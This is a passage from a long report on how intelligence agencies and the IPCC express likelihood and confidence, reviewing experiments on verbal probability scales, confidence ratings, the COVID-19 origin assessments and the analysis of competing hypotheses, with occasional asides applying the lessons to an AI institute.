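The brackets worked because readers didn't have to look anything up. Fewer than half of the people who could click or hover ever did so. Kent's supporters had wanted his chart on the inside back cover of every estimate, but this result suggests that most readers would never have turned to it. Readers also varied more in their understanding of "unlikely" than of "likely", so the words that warn of improbable events are less reliable.

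The overlap score is too low for readers who interpret a word more narrowly than the official band. A reader who thinks "likely" means 60 to 70 per cent scores only 40, although that whole range is inside the band. Mandel and Irwin dealt with this in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), using a measure that doesn't lower the score for a narrower range. Agreement rose in all four groups and was still highest with the brackets.

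The same paper describes another experiment, in which 1,202 people recruited online read an invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 endangered civilians would survive or die. The forecast used terms from NATO's five-step scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 per cent. People who saw only the word gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent, whether the word was "likely" or "unlikely". Much of this came from people who seem to answer "50" when they don't know, and excluding them moved both medians into the official ranges. Even so, people's estimates matched the scale much better when they saw the numbers. The numbers alone worked as well as the numbers and words together, so Mandel and Irwin suggest that agencies could drop the words.

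David Budescu and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with sentences from IPCC reports, though with much lower agreement. In one of their studies, readers' best estimates fell inside the official range 19 per cent of the time when they had access to a table of the ranges and 30 per cent when the sentence included the numbers. Wintle and colleagues think agreement was low partly because the IPCC's categories overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66 per cent, which includes everything that counts as "very likely".

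Professionals may not do much better at the bottom of the scale. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart of people with possible links to an insurgent group. Each link was labelled with a phrase, mostly from the British scale, and the participants marked the probability that the person belonged to the group. They understood most of the phrases as British analysts intend them. But their median for "remote chance", which officially means at most 5 per cent, was 30 per cent, and individual answers ran from 5 to 65. They put "highly unlikely" at 10 per cent, which reversed the order of the two lowest terms on the scale. They also read "realistic possibility" as 60 per cent, although it officially means less than 50.

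The Dutch participants were reading a foreign language and had not been shown the scale, so a British minister might well do better. But allies read each other's reports, and some readers could mistake a risk of 1 in 1,000 for one closer to 1 in 3. Dhami and colleagues hoped that darker or thicker lines on the chart might replace the words, but neither worked better.

### How much accuracy rounding costs

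Even a reader who knows the scale perfectly loses some accuracy. Friedman and colleagues measured how much, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by the intelligence community's research arm. The volunteers gave percentage forecasts on 380 questions about events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better. They then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band and scored the forecasts again.

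For "likely" the midpoint is 67.5 per cent. If an event really has a 79 per cent chance, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.166. One who says 67.5 per cent can expect (0.79 − 0.675)², or about 0.013, more, which is 8 per cent worse. Over the whole tournament the average losses looked like this:

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Loss with ICD 203's seven bands | Loss with seven equal bands | Loss with three bands |
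|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2 per cent each year | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% |

Friedman and colleagues found that rounding consistently made forecasts worse, but with ICD 203's bands the loss for most forecasters was only about 0.001 on a Brier score of 0.153. An agency that dropped the seven words would therefore gain little accuracy. The stronger reason for printing numbers is that readers misunderstand the words, though this study did not measure that.

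Superforecasters lost far more accuracy with seven equal bands than with ICD 203's seven unequal ones. The scales differ mainly at the ends, where equal bands lump together everything below about 14 per cent and ICD 203 has a separate band below 5. The superforecasters were evidently good at recognising when something was almost impossible, and the equal bands discarded that information. This is good evidence for finer distinctions at the ends, at least when the forecaster is very good.

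For everyone else the evidence is mixed. When the researchers rounded forecasts below 14 per cent to the middle of that band, accuracy fell by 3.4 per cent on average but improved slightly on the median question, because some forecasters had been too sure that events would not happen. So an ordinary analyst's "1 in 100,000" may contain no more information than "remote", and might mislead by looking like a calculation. With only 380 questions, the tournament could not show whether anyone can tell 1 in 200 from 1 in 100,000 by judgment. An institute that wants to publish such figures would need firmer evidence for them, such as accident records or a detailed model of how the harm could occur.

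The study has other limits. The volunteers were not professional analysts, and on average they made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. Nobody asked them to choose words for likelihood, so the rounding only simulates what analysts do. The study's argument that real analysts, with more training and closer teamwork, would lose more from rounding is plausible but untested.

### The case for words and proposals to change the scale

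The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. Mark Lowenthal, in a widely used textbook, questions whether anything separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except the analyst's greater conviction. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) adds that the numbers people put on their intuitions are usually overconfident.

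The objection is weaker than it looks, because each official word already stands for a range of numbers. Analysts who follow the scale must decide roughly where their judgment falls on it before picking a word. To a reader who knows the scale, "likely (55–80%)" claims no more precision than "likely". Overconfidence is a fault in the judgment, and an analyst who is too sure can write "almost certain" as easily as "97 per cent", though the number makes the mistake easier to find afterwards.

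Another argument for words is that people find them easier and more natural than numbers, and can use them to express vagueness about the probability itself, as Dhami (2018) notes. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people prefer to give probabilities in words and receive them in numbers, so the convenience is mostly the writer's. Officials' preferences are less clear. The DIA's readers liked percentages in 1976, but the people interviewed a year later in the other study saw no great need for them.

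Analysts may also fear for their reputations, since a number is easier to hold against them. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability, numbers protected their credibility better than words if the event occurred, while words did better if it didn't. With high probabilities, the choice between words and numbers made no difference.

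Collins and Mandel also found that people infer advice more readily from words than from numbers, which matters for anyone who has to inform ministers without steering them. Kent had already warned that calling a 30 per cent chance of something serious "improbable" would probably sound more dismissive than the writer meant. An official might reasonably prepare for a 30 per cent chance of an epidemic but do nothing about an "improbable" one.

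Analysts can get used to expressing likelihood in numbers. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit ran a trial in which its analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Alan Barnes, who led the trial, reported that staff resisted at first, especially over percentages, but later accepted the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments. Friedman and colleagues found that education and numeracy hardly predicted who could make finer distinctions, but an hour of training in probability helped.

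Reformers disagree about whether the scale needs more detail or less. Wintle and colleagues suggest that fields dealing with rare events might need narrower ranges at the ends of the scale, perhaps 0 to 1 per cent, but they warn that readers may not be able to distinguish more than seven terms. A former analyst proposes only four bands, including "possible" for 30 to 50 per cent, in *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The former analyst argues that analysts would find four bands easier to use and would be more accurate with them.

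The accuracy claim is doubtful. The piece objects that analysts must judge probabilities to within five points, but the American bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are 25 points wide. Friedman and colleagues did not test four bands, but going from seven bands to three raised the average loss from under 1 per cent to nearly 12. Fewer bands would also worsen the problem with rare catastrophes, since the author apparently counts everything under 30 per cent as unlikely.

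The claim about use is harder to dismiss. The author wrote and edited thousands of assessments and says that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, because analysts wrote "likely" or "unlikely" without consulting the scale. This is one person's recollection, but if it is typical, a reader who looks up "likely" in the official table may find a meaning the writer did not intend. Requiring analysts to give the range in brackets would deal with that, because they would have to consult the scale to copy the numbers. However, the American scale has no range for risks below 1 per cent.

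## Confidence levels

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and another, from a stranger's pocket, could be weighted either way. Anyone who had to state the chance of heads on the next toss would say 50 per cent for both coins, which is a "roughly even chance" on the ICD 203 scale. An analyst would have high confidence in that judgment for the first coin and low confidence for the second, because the evidence about the first is much stronger.

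In practice, new evidence can change the judgment about the unexamined coin much more than the judgment about the tested one. Suppose each coin now lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If every possible weighting of the unexamined coin seemed equally probable beforehand, a standard formula gives its chance of heads as (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75 per cent. For the tested coin, with its earlier 10,000 tosses included, the same formula gives (5,008 + 1) / (10,010 + 2), or 50.03 per cent.

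### One sentence for each

Under ICD 203, an analyst must not put a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood term. The only reason ODNI gives is "to avoid confusion". Some readers of the sentence "We have moderate confidence that Norland will probably test the missile" will think that "moderate confidence" repeats "probably", and others will think that it makes the test less likely. The analyst should instead write: "Norland will probably test the missile. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because only one of our three sources has been reliable before."

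The rule grew out of complaints from senior officials. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at the ODNI, responded by directing the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the president's daily briefing to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements, according to a 2019 National Intelligence University study released by ODNI (2024). The ODNI extended this to all agencies in 2015.

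Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences keeps the two ideas apart, but readers still need to know what "moderate" confidence means, and ICD 203 doesn't define it. The ODNI lists what confidence may be based on but doesn't specify how much evidence or understanding an analyst needs for high, moderate or low confidence.

The university's researchers looked at how agencies had defined confidence levels for themselves. Most had adopted the three levels that the National Intelligence Council uses. All put the most weight on the quality of sources, but only some also counted the number and kind of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Suppose two reliable sources report that Norland, which has staged false preparations before, has fuelled a missile. An agency that looks mainly at the sources could report high confidence, while one that also counts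 possible deception could report low confidence from the same evidence. An official comparing the two reports would think the agencies disagreed about the evidence, when they had only defined confidence differently.

The researchers also thought that analysts defaulted to "moderate" in most products. They did not count labels, so this is an impression, but it is plausible, since an analyst without a definition takes the least risk by choosing the middle level. The university's study found that agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence in December 2018, despite the 2015 rule. It ends with four options: define the levels properly, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing. The ODNI has since amended ICD 203 without adding a definition.

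### The British ratings

The UK government publishes criteria of the kind that ICD 203 lacks. British analysts use a common evaluation tool to assess each key judgment in three categories:

1. **Information base:** the information and sources behind the assessment.
2. **Analytical rigour:** how the analysts examined that information.
3. **Complexity and volatility:** how the subject itself affects the assessment, for instance because the situation is changing quickly.

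They then choose a single rating of high, moderate or low, and add a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence.

The statement is more useful than the rating. A low rating could mean that the sources are poor, that the analysts had only one afternoon, or that the facts change weekly. An official would respond to these by ordering more collection, asking for more analysis, or asking again next month, respectively, but couldn't tell from the rating alone which applied. The published guidance also has no formula for combining the three categories into one rating, so two British analysts could still rate the same judgment differently, though they would have considered the same categories.

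### How the IPCC builds confidence

Climate scientists had to solve a similar problem, because the IPCC's reports combine physical measurements, computer models and expert opinion. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The authors of a chapter rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency.
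2. They rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high.
3. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give a confidence level or a probability. If only one of the two has the top rating, they do the same where possible, and otherwise report the two ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the ratings.
4. When they give a confidence level, they choose from five, from very low to very high. They should reserve the lowest two for areas of major concern and explain why they are presenting such findings at all.
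5. They write a "traceable account" in the chapter, describing the evidence and agreement so that readers can follow the route to the label.

The method still leaves some room for judgment. Step 3 does not cover three of the nine possible combinations, including medium evidence with medium agreement. Authors can also assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings, as long as confidence generally rises with the ratings.

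Counting agreement towards confidence is risky, because experts can agree for bad reasons, as most American intelligence agencies did about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it. They suggest that each author write down their own assessment before the discussion starts, a practice any institute could easily copy.

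Unlike the ODNI, the IPCC also tells authors to give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and they can then leave out the confidence level. They must not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. So they could say the tested coin is about as likely as not to land heads, but for the unexamined coin they would report limited evidence and give no probability.

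The IPCC's rules would often prevent any statement of likelihood for new risks, where evidence is thin and experts disagree. This protects readers from unsupported numbers, but it can leave an official without an estimate. A minister who must decide this week whether to restrict an AI model can't wait for robust evidence, and may find a rough probability with a plain warning more useful than "limited evidence, low agreement".

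Written criteria do not guarantee consistent use. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scheme inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

### Where COVID-19 came from

The disagreement among U.S. intelligence agencies about the origin of COVID-19 is a good test of what readers can learn from confidence levels. The agencies considered natural exposure to an infected animal and an accident connected with laboratory research in Wuhan, which could include a researcher becoming infected while collecting samples. President Biden asked for a new assessment in 2021, and the agencies split. The table compares their positions in ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) with those in ODNI (2023).

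| Most likely origin | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural exposure | National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies, low confidence | National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies, no level given |
| Laboratory-associated incident | One unnamed agency, moderate confidence | Energy Department and FBI, no level given |
| Undecided | Three unnamed agencies | CIA and one unnamed agency |

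The 2021 document showed that no agency thought its evidence was strong. The agencies lacked samples and full data from the earliest patients, and most of their reports fitted both explanations. They also named what would settle the question, such as the path by which the virus passed from an animal to a person, or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close relative before the outbreak. This was good practice, and all of this information came from the explanatory text around the confidence labels.

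The reader could not tell how probable either explanation was, because "most likely", with two candidates, could mean 51 per cent or 95. The reader also could not tell whether the one agency with moderate confidence, which Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren’t Scientific Conclusions* identifies as the FBI, had better grounds than the others or a looser definition of "moderate". The ODNI attributed the agencies' disagreement mainly to how they weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both.

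The assessment of COVID-19's origins also broke ICD 203's rule against putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It reported that most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered". A few pages later it repeated the judgment without "probably", so a reader might wonder whether the agencies meant something stronger. The finding that the virus was not a biological weapon had no confidence level. Under the IPCC's rules, readers can assume high confidence when a finding gives a likelihood without a confidence level, but ICD 203 has no such convention.

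In 2023 the Energy Department moved to the laboratory explanation of COVID-19's origin. The ODNI's report that June said the department and the FBI had reached this view "for different reasons" but did not give the reasons. It also left out their confidence levels, as ProPublica pointed out. Press reports put the Energy Department at low confidence and the FBI at moderate.

Journalists disagreed about the Energy Department's earlier position. Scientific American reported that the department had switched from a natural origin to a laboratory origin, with low confidence both times, while ProPublica reported that it had been undecided. The ODNI's counts fit ProPublica's account more simply, since the natural-origin group stayed at four agencies while the undecided group fell from three to two. The starting position matters because a move from undecided to "most likely" might take only a small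 change in probability.

The CIA made that move in January 2025. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* quotes its statement, which again put the two scales in one sentence by assessing "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely" than a natural one. The agency had no new intelligence and still considered both origins plausible. John Ratcliffe, the new CIA director, had long favoured the laboratory explanation, as Fortune (2025) reported, although a source told NBC News that the review was finished before President Trump took office. Analysts can properly change their minds by reasoning better about old evidence, but under ICD 203 they should then explain the new reasoning. "Low confidence" does not explain it, and a reader could not tell whether the CIA had gone from 50 per cent to 55 or to 75.

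By June 2026, ODNI's public statements on COVID's origins no longer carried confidence labels. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, the page that introduced nearly 400 pages of declassified records, refers to "the virus' lab-leak origins" as fact. ICD 203 probably does not cover a press page, since it governs analytic products, but the public is unlikely to know the difference. The agencies were still divided, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*.

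One of the released records shows how an assessment can be read in different ways when it doesn't explain its likelihood and confidence. In May 2020 analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory placed "equal weight" on three scenarios for the origin of SARS-CoV-2: natural emergence, the accidental release of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the accidental release of a modified one. If they meant equal probabilities, the chance of a laboratory origin was two in three, which is "likely" on the ICD 203 scale. If they meant that they didn't know enough to rank the scenarios, the two-thirds figure is meaningless. The Statesman's article gave a third reading, describing the assessment as giving equal weight to laboratory and natural origins.

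U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that CIA officer James Erdman testified that between 2021 and 2023 managers altered or buried analysts' findings of a laboratory origin. The CIA called the testimony "dishonest political theater". If Erdman is right, the published labels did not match what the analysts believed. Readers may not have the full record for some time. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported in November that the ODNI says it can release no more records and that a retired CIA officer disputes this.

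### Does confidence add anything to a probability?

A sceptic can argue that confidence is just a second, vaguer probability. Analysts with weak evidence should already have avoided extreme probabilities, so a "low confidence" label counts the same weakness twice. The university's researchers partly agree. They note that the same factors matter for both measures and call it nonsensical to judge an invasion almost certain with low confidence. The COVID-19 assessment has the same problem, because the agencies explained that plausible arguments for the rival explanation had reduced their confidence, when such arguments ought to lower the probability.

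Officials may also find the extra layer a nuisance. In spring 2011, advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and their estimates ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. If the raid had to happen that night or never, he would have needed only a single best probability.

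Confidence levels matter because officials can often wait for more evidence before acting. Suppose a bet costs £55 and pays £100 if the next toss is heads. At 50 per cent it is a bad bet on either coin. Watching ten tosses first would be worthless for the tested coin, because even ten heads in a row would leave the chance at about 50 per cent. For the unexamined coin, six or more heads would raise the chance above 55 per cent and make the bet worthwhile, so the opportunity to watch is worth about £9 on average. Two judgments with the same probability can therefore justify different actions, and officials can't tell from the probability alone which one is worth investigating further.

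A single confidence label can still mean any of three things that Friedman and Zeckhauser separate in *Analytic Confidence* (2017): how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how far new information could move the judgment. These can vary independently. On the origin of COVID-19, the evidence was poor and one good discovery could have moved the judgment a long way, but the agencies expected China to keep blocking the search. An official who took "low confidence" as a reason to wait for better evidence would still not have had it five years later.

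The published version of that work, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), includes two experiments. In one, each of the three meanings had its own effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In the other, people with no experience assessing uncertainty consistently distinguished among the three when making political forecasts. So the distinctions are usable, though the experiments did not test whether using them improves decisions.

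Analysts could replace the three-level label with a statement of how particular new evidence would change their estimate, such as "about 50 per cent now, and about 75 if the next ten tosses include eight heads". An AI institute can do this more easily than the COVID-19 analysts could, because it can often run the missing test itself, while they depended on Beijing for new evidence.

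## Structured analytic techniques and the experiments on them

An analyst can choose the right likelihood term and confidence level despite reasoning badly. Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures that analysts use, alone or in a group, to lay out their reasoning and catch their own biases. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), follows the official handbook, the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, in sorting them into three kinds. Diagnostic techniques bring out assumptions and arguments, contrarian techniques challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques help analysts think of new possibilities.

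### Why Richards Heuer promoted them

The techniques owe much of their standing to Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran whose interest in them began with the case of Yuri Nosenko, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service. A string of suspicious events seemed to show that the KGB had sent Nosenko to spread false information, but Heuer concluded that the American agencies had made too little effort to find other explanations (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*).

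Heuer argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA in 1999, that such mistakes have a general psychological cause. The mind cannot process everything in a hard problem, so it relies on rules of thumb that are often useful but can mislead. Analysts may look for evidence that supports what they already think (confirmation bias), stay too close to the first important report they read (anchoring), expect foreign leaders to behave as their own would (mirror imaging), or drift into agreement with colleagues (groupthink). Writing down each step of an analysis gives colleagues a chance to see where one of these biases affected it. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, called Heuer's success in getting agencies to accept the techniques remarkable.

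Congress had less to do with the adoption of structured techniques than many accounts suggest. The 2004 Act asks only for alternative analysis "as appropriate" and prescribes no technique, although Mandel and Tetlock, and Stephen Coulthart in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, write that it mandated them. The ODNI went a little further in ICD 203, which requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". Mandel and Tetlock take this to mean structured techniques, though an analyst could reasonably argue that other methods would satisfy it.

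### Three ways to challenge a judgment

In a key assumptions check, analysts list what must be true for their main judgment to hold, ask how they know each item, and consider what would follow if it were wrong. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper built on such a check. The analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, set out the evidence for and against each, and noted the gaps. They also asked whether any assumption had once been correct but no longer was. That would have been a good question to ask about Iraq in 2002, because Iraq had concealed weapons in the past.

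*Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* traces devil's advocacy to 1587, when the Vatican appointed someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. In an intelligence agency, one analyst or a small team builds the best possible case against a judgment that colleagues hold firmly, whether or not they agree with that case. Because objecting is their assigned job, they don't risk their reputations by doing it. But their colleagues know they are playing a part, which makes the case easier to ignore.

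In red-team analysis, in the narrower sense, a group takes the adversary's place and works out what it would do with the adversary's aims, information and habits. This is mainly a remedy for mirror imaging. An American analyst may think Norland would be foolish to test a missile during trade talks, while a group playing Norland's generals might see the talks as the best moment to look strong. The military has long used the method. AI companies use the term instead for attempts to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the weakness.

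### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses. In the 1999 chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommended it especially for controversial issues, where analysts may later have to show how they reached a judgment. It has eight steps, which have changed slightly over the years. The version below is the one used in the main experiment on the technique:

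1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that only one can be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Go along each row and rate how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, usually from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
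5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check how far the result depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

Steps 3 and 4 are the most appealing part. Suppose an analyst in 2002 had entered "Iraq says it has no weapons" in a row of the matrix. Iraq would have said so whether it was hiding weapons or had destroyed them, so the analyst should have removed the row.

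Step 5 is harder to defend. It appears to borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a general theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but hardly any single report could refute "Norland is about to test a missile". Much of the evidence on such a question only makes a hypothesis more or less probable, and an analyst who counts only negative ratings discards the information in the positive ones. A hypothesis that fits four items very well and conflicts strongly with one scores −2, and ranks below a hypothesis that fits almost nothing but conflicts mildly with one item.

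A small matrix shows how the count can pick the wrong hypothesis. In this example, Norland is preparing to launch a rocket, either to put a weather satellite into orbit or to test a missile. The analyst thinks the two are equally probable before seeing any evidence. The table gives the probability of each item of evidence under each hypothesis, and asterisks mark the cells that the analyst rates as inconsistent.

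| Evidence | If it is a satellite launch | If it is a missile test |
|---|---|---|
| Military crews are preparing the rocket | 0.05* | 0.6 |
| The rocket stands on a civilian launch pad | 0.5 | 0.3* |
| Norland announced the launch in advance | 0.5 | 0.3* |
| Number of inconsistent items | 1 | 2 |

The satellite has less evidence against it, so an unweighted count favours it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, favours the missile test. If the items of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, the analyst can multiply the probabilities in each column, which gives 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 for the satellite and 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054 for the missile test. The odds are about 4.3 to 1 in favour of a missile test, or a probability of 81 per cent.

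The count goes wrong because it treats the three items as equally important. Military crews are 12 times as likely in a missile test as in a satellite launch. The civilian pad and the announcement are each only 1.7 times as likely in a satellite launch as in a missile test, or 2.8 times as likely together. The five-point scale doesn't solve the problem, because the hypotheses tie if the analyst rates the military crews −2 and the other two marked items −1 each.

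Heuer's instructions do not define "consistent", so they do not settle whether an analyst should mark a probability of 0.3 as inconsistent. A defender could say that a careful analyst would not, and with only the military crews marked, the technique would choose the missile test. But as Mandel and Tetlock point out, one analyst may take "consistent" to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third a general resemblance. Two analysts who agree on every fact could therefore fill in the matrix differently and reach opposite conclusions. An analyst following Step 6 would find that the result is fragile, since removing either the pad or the announcement leaves a tie, but would not learn which hypothesis is right.

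The matrix also omits how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence. If Norland launched satellites ten times as often as it tested missiles, the same evidence would leave a satellite launch about 2.3 times as probable as a missile test, but the matrix would be the same.

### The trial of 50 analysts

The best test of the technique used working analysts. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts attending regular training into two equal groups. One group learned the technique in a half-day session and then had to use it on a problem. The other group worked on the same problem however they liked and had their training afterwards. The analysts had been in the job for an average of 14 months.

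The problem concerned a man captured in an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts learned what share of each tribe had each of 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, and which traits the man had. They then judged the probability that he belonged to each tribe. By Bayes' rule, assuming the traits are independent within each tribe, the answers are 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent, so he most probably belonged to the third tribe, although the fourth is the largest.

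| | Used the technique | Used no set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error of the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 12% | 52% |
| Final conclusion matched their own earlier working | 64% | 100% |
| Correlation between ratings of each trait's usefulness and its real value | 0.68 | 0.17 |

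The analysts who used the technique were no more accurate. Their average error was slightly larger, though the difference could be chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 in the technique's favour to 0.11 against it, which makes a large benefit on this problem unlikely. Their probabilities were also less coherent. Mandel and Tetlock call this difference significant, but the tests on the sums fall just short of the usual threshold. The evidence is firmer that incoherence accounted for a larger share of the trained group's error.

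Analysts who used the technique were much better at recognizing which traits were informative, but their probability estimates were no more accurate. Part of the reason may be that few of them considered how common each tribe was, which the technique does not prompt them to do. Someone who ignored all 12 traits and just gave the tribes' population shares would have had an average error of 0.095, less than half that of either group.

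Many of the trained analysts also did not follow the technique. Only 5 of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as step 5 requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Only one applied the scoring rule consistently. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 20 reorganized the data by themselves, and 14 of those drew much the same matrix. The study therefore compared structure that analysts chose with structure that a trainer gave them. It did not measure how the technique performs when followed exactly, but an agency that pays for the training will get analysts who use it much as these did.

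Nine of the 25 analysts reached a final conclusion that differed from their own revised matrix, which casts doubt on Heuer's claim that the technique leaves an audit trail. A reviewer who later read those nine matrices would have learned little about why the analysts decided as they did.

### Adjusting and averaging the answers

The researchers improved the same analysts' answers far more by correcting them afterwards. They first adjusted each set of four probabilities to total 100 per cent, changing the numbers as little as possible. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which total 120, would each drop by five points. This cut the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 0.09, 61 per cent below where it started.

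Averaging works here as it did for graders' marks, because individual errors partly cancel out. Most of the gain came from the first two or three analysts. An AI institute could average separate estimates from three evaluators.

The size of the gain needs some caution, because 0.15 is a worse score than the 0.135 that someone who knew nothing would get by giving each tribe 25 per cent. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error by a comparable amount, since an average of random guesses drifts towards an even split. But the average of real analysts' answers ranked the tribes better as the group grew, unlike the average of random numbers. So the analysts did know something, and averaging combined what they knew.

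### Later experiments

Real evidence is rarely as exact as the evidence about the tribes. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented police cases with vaguer information. In each case, a graffiti suspect might be a gang member or a street artist. The suspect's record came with words such as "likely", and two informants' claims came with codes rating the source's reliability and the information's credibility. Participants first said what probability each word and code meant to them, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to work out what each person should have concluded from their own reading of the evidence.

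The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use the technique, in the software analysts typically use for it. Those participants did no better than the others on several tests of consistency, such as whether they gave similar answers to two cases with the same structure. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. People who used the technique also gave weight to evidence that favoured neither explanation. The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment did not directly measure accuracy.

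Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment, from 2020, that they ran with Daniel Irwin. Participants playing analysts judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using the technique. Afterwards, their probabilities were less consistent with one another and no more accurate than a control group's. When the researchers averaged several people's answers, the averages were less accurate after the technique than before it, and the gap grew as they included more people. An organization that used the technique and also averaged its analysts' judgments might therefore lose some of the benefit of averaging.

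Participants in that experiment also counted two items of evidence as separate support even though the items always occurred together, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious. This is a serious weakness for intelligence work. If Curveball's account of Iraq's mobile weapons facilities had appeared in five reports, an analyst could have entered it in five rows as separate evidence.

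Other researchers using different tasks also found little benefit. Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. In a 2020 study, 191 law students investigated a suspect, some after learning the technique and others after only reading about cognitive bias. The two groups rated the suspect's guilt similarly, and both preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of the students who learned the technique said they had used the matrix.

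The layout of Heuer's matrix may be a poor choice. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same evidence in Heuer's matrix, with hypotheses in columns, in a matrix with hypotheses in rows, or in plain text. Only the people who saw hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely solely on supporting evidence. The researchers suggest that reading along a row lets people consider one hypothesis at a time, and that the eye moves more easily from side to side. The sample was mostly young women who were not analysts, so the result needs repeating, but an agency could make the change for almost nothing.

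In a separate study in the same paper, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias on similar tasks. They also took account of how credible the evidence was. If analysts rarely have the bias, a technique for correcting it can't help them much. However, these were short problems with two hypotheses, and nobody had a stake in the answers. The analysts who misjudged Iraq had believed for years that the weapons existed, alongside colleagues who shared that belief, and no laboratory task has reproduced those conditions.

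### The techniques in real reports

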